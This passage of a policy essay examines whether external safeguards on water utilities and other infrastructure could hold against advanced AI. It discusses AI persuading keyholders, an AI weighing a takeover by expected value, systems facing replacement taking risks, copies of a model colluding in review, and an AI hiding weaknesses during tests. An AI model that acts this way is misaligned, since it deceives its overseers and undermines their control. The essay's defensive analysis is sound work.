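That help has been uneven. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress created technical assistance and technology grant programmes for water security but did not specify funding for some of them. Hinchman adds that the 2027 budget request for the CISA work that includes technical assistance to infrastructure owners was about 65% below the 2026 level. Charities and companies fill some of the gap. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes a new group that helps vulnerable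 rural utilities find assistance.

The Water Cyber Shield Act would provide $600 million a year, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article by Franklin Kramer and two colleagues. If the government divided that equally among community water systems, each would get about $12,000, much less than a technician's salary. The money would probably be better spent on specialists who each look after dozens of small systems.

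Jackson is more optimistic about incentives, arguing that a company or country that manages the risks of AI well could overtake a rival that adopted it sooner, because losses from accidents offset the gains from AI. This is plausible for a manufacturer that pays for its own accidents, but less so for a waterworks, which has no competitors and whose customers bear most of the harm.

### The OT Cyber Coalition's proposals

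In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* argued that keeping infrastructure running should become a central aim of American policy on AI security. The report drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the cybersecurity industry. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover basic security, the use of AI to defend operational technology, and resilience during disruption. According to The IT Nerd, they include stronger requirements for manufacturers to build secure products, protection for old equipment that nobody can patch, and money for operators that can't afford security.

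The coalition's members stand to gain from such policies, which is a reason to look for independent support for each proposal. In *Evaluating and Improving NIST Cybersecurity Resources* (2022), the coalition described itself as a group of cybersecurity vendors founded by Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable. Several of these companies sell tools that find and monitor industrial devices, and new rules or public money would bring them customers.

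The coalition's October proposal asked CISA to issue a binding directive on the operational technology in federal buildings, which would require each agency to name a responsible official, list its equipment, divide its networks and test its recovery plans. *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GAO, the congressional audit office, had just found that only 7 of 22 agencies had fully met an existing requirement to list their connected devices, two years after the deadline. The missed deadline supports the coalition's diagnosis but also suggests that an order alone may not be enough. Greig reports that the directive would not bind private or local operators, but that the coalition hopes they would treat it as a model.

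Other companies that commented on the directive also had commercial interests. John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells software for updating connected devices, objected that the proposal left out patching. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, which sells tools for dividing networks, supported the proposal and said that patching would not remove the risk and that agencies should divide their networks. Both points are sound, and many plants need both measures. The coalition also recommends changing default passwords and naming a responsible official, measures that would earn its members very little.

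John Strand, who owns a security testing company, told The IT Nerd that the November recommendations were excellent but 15 or 20 years late. He doubts that people who write such advice understand old plants, where some equipment can't be replaced or even separated from the network without disrupting an essential service. His objection is a good reason to fund engineers who can work on particular sites. It is less persuasive against the cheapest measures, such as changing default passwords, which would disrupt few plants.

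### What RAND's experts considered feasible

Political obstacles also dominate the findings of *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). The paper reports a *Delphi study*, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group responded. In January and February 2025, 24 American experts on AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might lead AI developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

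The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and by the last round they had become more sceptical of their feasibility. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and rated mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on steps that don't need the federal government, such as disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who report problems.

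These ratings combine desirability and feasibility, so a low rating doesn't show that a measure would fail if Congress adopted it. The panel was small, and it answered more than a year before AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations. In at least one area, policy has since gone further than the panel's pessimism might suggest. In November 2026 the federal government made DNA screening a condition of research funding, although the rule covers a single industry and leaves out private buyers.

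RAND asked about AI developers, so the experts' doubts about mandatory standards don't directly apply to infrastructure owners. American power companies had been under binding cybersecurity standards for more than a decade when the panel met.

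## Whether external safeguards hold against a system more capable than their designers

Even a waterworks that follows every rule and makes repairs on time relies on safeguards that people designed against dangers they had thought of. A *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than any person at almost all mental work, might find a way around them that nobody had considered. Nobody has tested an industrial safeguard against such a system, so the evidence is indirect and comes from mathematics, physics, experiments with current models and the record of human attackers.

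### Limits that bind any intelligence

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, makes the most developed case that safeguards could hold. They present the case as a hypothesis to test and don't promise a perfect defence. The case has three premises.

1. Some limits bind any intelligence. They come from computational complexity (how much calculation a problem requires), information theory (how much anyone can learn from a signal) and physics.
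2. Engineers can build safeguards on those limits, so that being cleverer doesn't help an attacker get through.
3. An attacker who can't break the safeguards has to go around them, mainly by persuading people, which may fail and may expose the attack.

Encryption is the usual example of a safeguard based on complexity. If a secret 128-bit key protects the programs in the waterworks' controllers, an attacker trying a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find it. This estimate assumes that no shortcut exists, which nobody has proved for most encryption. In 2026, AI models found shortcuts to two problems that researchers had believed were harder.

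HAWK, which nobody had deployed yet, is a proposed method of signing digital messages that is meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos found an unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, which speeds up the search for a key. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. Halving 128 bits would reduce the search from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The search still takes exponential time, so doubling the size of the keys would restore the margin, but it would also remove much of HAWK's appeal.

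The other shortcut refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption of computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that the time any method needs must also grow exponentially with *n*. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with AI in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that an internal model discovered, with a proof that a computer can check. The time this method needs grows more slowly than exponentially.

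The refutation has no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Still, a defender should treat a complexity limit as an estimate, leave a generous margin and be ready to replace the algorithm.

*10 quick takes about AGI* objects more generally that complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI can do. Its results mainly describe how fully general methods behave as problems grow, whereas an attacker needs to solve only one particular case. For example, an engineer may have chosen a password that is easy to guess, even though long random passwords are hard to guess.

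Information theory offers firmer limits. Suppose an engineer shares a secret random digit with the night shift and wants to send them a one-digit dose. The engineer adds the secret digit to the dose and drops any tens, so a dose of 5 and a secret digit of 8 produce the message 3. An eavesdropper who sees the 3 can't rule out any dose, however much computing power they have, because each of the ten possible secret digits would give a different dose.

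This is a *one-time pad*. It works only if the secret digits are truly random, never reused, and at least as many as the digits in the message. It also doesn't prevent tampering. Someone who changes the 3 to a 4 raises the dose to 6 without knowing the original dose, so the plant would need a separate code to confirm that the message is genuine.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater use a story to illustrate how such safeguards combine. Alice and Bob exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan gains abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add defences. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals, adopt encryption that resists quantum computers and finally use a one-time pad. With each step, AIvan needs more time, computing power or energy, and Alice and Bob have a better chance of noticing the attack.

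Physics also limits what a machine can do and what anyone can predict. A pump can't deliver more than its motor and pipes allow, whatever command it receives. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow until prediction becomes impossible. If an error doubles every hour, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten hours. An AI planning an attack would therefore have to accept some uncertainty. A comment in the online discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that an AI could still far exceed human ability without being omniscient, as would one equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people, each working at 100 times human speed.

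*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) identifies what is probably the greater danger, which is that a sufficiently intelligent AI may find a way to invalidate the assumptions of a system that relies on a hard limit. Such an AI is unlikely to break the limit itself. For example, if a caustic soda pump is sized to be safe only at the normal flow of water, an agent could cause an overdose by waiting for the flow to fall at night.

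### People as the weak point

A longer key gives no added protection if a keyholder hands it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people *side channels*, routes that bypass a security system instead of defeating it. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the attacker, so a defender gains by leaving people as the only way in. They also recommend requiring several people to approve an action and splitting a key among several holders through *shared-secret schemes*.

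In a simple shared-secret scheme, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret. One holder alone learns nothing about it, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Replacing the line with a curve that takes three points to determine would make the scheme require three holders. An AI that persuaded one holder to reveal their point would still not have the secret.

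The evidence on persuasion is worrying for safeguards that depend on human approval. Import AI (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations about policy issues and charitable giving. AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. The participants weren't guarding anything, so the results may not apply to trained staff who expect manipulation. But they do suggest a simple safeguard: limit how much and how fast an agent can write to the people who approve its requests.

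In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined superintelligence in text conversations and tried to persuade volunteer gatekeepers to release it. Some gave in and others refused. Because he played few games and kept the transcripts private, the results show only that a determined person can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper to give in.

If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each of three keyholders, and their decisions are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of persuading all three. A single argument that works on everyone would remove that independence, and the same problem arises with any layers of protection that can fail for a shared reason. Keyholders with different jobs and employers, who can't all receive the same message, would be better than three colleagues in one office.

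### Too many systems and too little time

Even if the RAND argument is right about the limits of any intelligence, those limits may not protect much infrastructure. Known attacks have worked within the laws of physics. Stuxnet got past an air gap, and the Hong Kong fraudsters succeeded without breaking any encryption. Safeguards that human attackers have already got around won't reliably stop a more capable AI unless engineers close the routes those attackers used.

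Engineers would have to do this in many places. If an AI approached the three keyholders at each of 1,000 plants, with a 0.8% chance of success at each plant, it would have a 99.97% chance of succeeding at one or more. Detection could lower that chance. Suppose the AI tries one plant at a time and gives up on each at the first refusal, and half of those who refuse raise an alarm that immediately puts every other plant on guard. The AI's overall chance of success then falls to about 1.6%. But if it contacts all 1,000 plants in the same minute, the alarm comes too late and the chance is 99.97% again.

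Hardening also takes time. If American authorities upgraded 2,000 community water systems a year, it would take 25 years to finish all 50,000, though the larger ones that serve most customers would take about two and a half years. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach depends on repeated testing and redesign, which is realistic if AI improves over decades but much less so if its abilities improve sharply within months. The upgrades need money and political support, and many officials don't yet regard a hostile superintelligence as a serious possibility.

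Securing existing equipment may not be enough, because a superintelligence might invent a weapon that nobody knows to guard against. An attacker can also use infrastructure itself as a weapon, for example by poisoning a town through its waterworks, so keeping the plant running isn't always the right goal.

The approach is still useful despite these objections. People can try to contain an AI at its source, by confining the model to a data centre, or at the point of harm, by protecting what it might attack. Confining the model involves only a handful of companies, but it does nothing about a stolen or open-weight model. Although protecting the targets means covering thousands of sites, it works against any developer's AI, including an obedient model whose owner is a criminal, a hostile government or a company trying to seize power. Training models to share human values wouldn't prevent such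 misuse if somebody could remove the training. Even a pessimist about superintelligence therefore has reason to reduce the number of people who can operate dangerous equipment alone.

### Hardening and deterrence

Gruetzemacher builds on the RAND work to argue that hardening can make some losses of control extremely costly to reverse rather than impossible. Planners would list the conditions that keep recovery possible, then engineer each one so that software can't remove it. In one of his examples, hardware stops robots unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. In another, people keep a physical means of shutting down every large power station, and restarting one requires two people to be present.

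Both are national-scale interlocks, and they would be useful whether or not an AI had hostile aims. But Gruetzemacher says the examples need far more technical detail. He expects a complete list to require many experts and continual revision, and it is unclear which organisation could manage it. He also warns legislators against preparing only for human attackers, and notes that many measures would have limited effect unless most countries adopted them.

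*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about AI seizing physical systems. Participants' priorities were to have more resilient infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis. The exercise gives some support for acting early because it shows what participants felt they lacked in the role-play, but it doesn't show whether those measures would have stopped a real AI.

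Gruetzemacher also expects hardening to deter an AI that weighs its chances of success. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and continuing to cooperate is worth 20. The AI gains by attempting a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 20%. Hardening that cuts that chance from 30% to 5% would therefore deter it.

The calculation changes if the AI expects its owners to replace it next week with a model that has different goals. Cooperation may then be worth only 1, which would make a 5% chance attractive. Gruetzemacher himself notes that systems about to be replaced may take significant risks. An AI that overestimates its chances might not be deterred either, and deterrence has no effect on accidents because they don't result from such a choice.

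Deterrence also requires the AI to believe that people would respond, which gives Gruetzemacher another reason to want countries prepared to live through a shutdown. A safeguard can deter the AI only if the AI knows about it, but publishing the safeguard also lets the AI study it.

Successful deterrence may only delay an attempt, because an AI that expects to become more capable or to receive more authority has a reason to behave well until its chances improve. Physical barriers are more dependable because they stop an attempt whether or not the AI has judged its chances correctly, so they are worth paying for even if they deter nothing.

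### Whether safety measures can make the eventual failure worse

Safeguards might do more harm than good if they postpone a failure until AI is more powerful. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would improve the climber's grip, but the climber would then fall from higher up, so a bystander should refuse to provide it.

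1. A safety failure will happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. Optimists reject the first premise, arguing that safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as an engineer or a switch. They add that the last bit of reliability is the hardest to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if protection and danger were evenly matched on average, a brief lapse would be enough to cause a disaster.

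These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1 in 10,000 a year, one will eventually happen, but the average wait is 10,000 years. If the chance is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the total chance of a disaster never exceeds 2%. The first premise therefore requires evidence that the annual risk won't fall fast enough to keep the total low, and nobody yet has evidence either way.

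The reply to the second premise is *mitigation*, which means limiting the damage when a failure comes, like putting cushions under the climber. Most external safeguards are a form of mitigation. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary mitigation, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI is about to release, and they accept that fixed handles on the rock, which the climber can grab during a fall, could be a good idea. But they doubt that mitigation can keep up with a much stronger AI, and they argue that it can backfire by making the timing of failures more variable. For example, if damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm, but a failure equally likely in year 2 or year 8 does 34 on average, even though the average date is the same.

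Others object to the third premise because it considers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but is obviously still right. They accept this and concede that comparable cases with AI are complicated. They are more doubtful that a serious failure would teach people to prevent the next one, since the same fallible institutions would have to apply the lessons. They also don't think anyone can be confident that AI's benefits would outweigh a final catastrophe.

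A commenter in the discussion *AI safety a climb to Armageddon* objects that some advocates want a pause in AI development as their main safety measure. A pause doesn't fit the paper's third premise, because it keeps AI from becoming more powerful. The paper's argument applies best to measures that make powerful AI easier to sell or deploy.

A relay on a dosing pump doesn't make any model more capable, so it resembles the hospital labels and aircraft checklists that Cappelen and colleagues exempt from their argument. It could still have the effect they fear if it reassures managers. Without the relay, the waterworks agent might cause a minor injury in its second year and lose its authority. If the relay prevents that injury, the agent might run for ten years, take over dosing in three neighbouring towns and then fail in a way the relay doesn't cover. The utility can avoid this by requiring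 a separate safety case for each extension of the agent's authority, and by not treating a lack of accidents as evidence that the agent is safe when the relay prevented them.

### How far lessons from accidents carry over

Most of the accidents described so far involved no adversary. Nobody deliberately caused the Therac-25 overdoses or the Iberian blackout, for example. Several fields have experience that may help with an AI that plans ways around its safeguards, but none of them matches the problem exactly.

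| Field | What carries over | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Careful, documented arguments that a system is unlikely to fail | It mostly deals with unplanned faults |
| Computer security | Designing for an attacker, with tightly restricted access | It usually protects systems made of parts that engineers understand individually |
| Protection against dishonest staff | Limiting and watching someone who needs access to do their job | Copies of one model may all be dishonest together |
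| Physical security | Realistic practice attacks | It has few general methods for measuring protection |
| Game theory for patrols and guards | Random schedules that an opponent can't exploit | It requires good knowledge of what the opponent can do |

The closest comparison is probably protection against dishonest staff. A bank has to let its tellers handle accounts, and a water utility that wants an AI agent to control chemical dosing has to give it access to the dosing system. The agent is easier to control in some ways, because the utility can record everything it does on the plant's systems, change its working rules overnight and test it with staged but convincing opportunities to misbehave. But people know much more about the motives and methods of dishonest colleagues than about those of an AI.

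Peer review can also be a weaker safeguard among copies of an AI model than among people. In a company of 1,000 people with two spies, a randomly chosen colleague who reviews one spy's work will be the other spy about once in 1,000 times. If 1,000 copies of a model share the same hidden aim, any copy that reviews another's work will always share that aim. A utility that uses AI to check AI needs a reviewer it has separate reasons to trust, even if that reviewer is less capable.

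Lessons about how safeguards work carry over to advanced AI better than failure rates do. The Therac-20's interlocks worked against software errors that nobody knew about because they responded to the state of the machine, whatever the cause. They would block the same dangerous state if an AI had produced it on purpose, as long as the AI couldn't disable them. Failure rates carry over less well because a relay that fails once in 100 random demands may fail every time against an opponent that acts only after finding it broken.

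Practice attacks give a better estimate of whether safeguards would hold. At American nuclear plants, inspectors first work through possible attacks on a model of the site, and then a mock force tries to reach the safety equipment while the guards try to stop it. A utility could similarly let an AI attack a full copy of its control system, disconnected from the real pumps. Passing would show only that the safeguards held against the AI used in the test. The utility would need to repeat the test whenever a much more capable AI appeared, and an AI could deliberately conceal a weakness to exploit later.

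### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same capable models as attackers, sometimes before attackers do. The weakness in HAWK was found while standards bodies were still evaluating the scheme, so its designers could change the keys without recalling any devices. Flaws that AI finds in an industrial controller before the manufacturer ships it should be almost as easy to fix.

Faster discovery of flaws in installed equipment helps only if somebody repairs them. Suppose researchers find ten flaws a year in a water utility's controllers, and the manufacturer publishes a patch for each. If the utility installs patches every six months, each patch waits three months on average, and about 2.5 published flaws are unpatched at any time. If AI doubles the rate of discovery, that number rises to five. For an office that updates every week, it rises only from about 0.1 to 0.2.

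Some flaws are never patched. Udinmwen (2026) reported that 42% of flaws in US water equipment had no fix. At that rate, about eight of the 20 flaws found at the waterworks each year would stay unpatched, leaving about 25 after three years. The figure covers many kinds of equipment, so it is only a rough guide to any one plant.

Publishing flaws does less harm if attackers would have found them anyway. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that the effect of better AI depends partly on who has access to it, what it costs and how fast it runs. If defenders get the best models some months before criminals do, they can find flaws first, but a plant that updates twice a year may spend most of that lead waiting for its next shutdown. Better-designed controllers will also reach plants slowly. If controllers last 20 years and a utility replaces them at an even rate,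 half the old ones will still be running after ten years.

AI could help plants that are slow to patch more by reducing the work around each patch than by finding new flaws. It could test an update on a simulated plant before the real one shuts down to install it, or write a gateway rule that blocks messages exploiting a flaw until the patch is installed. People should check such a rule before it takes effect, because a defensive agent that can change the gateway by itself also has dangerous access. Many plants have simpler problems. A tool that found forgotten modems would have helped the American water utilities attacked in July 2026 more than one that found new flaws.
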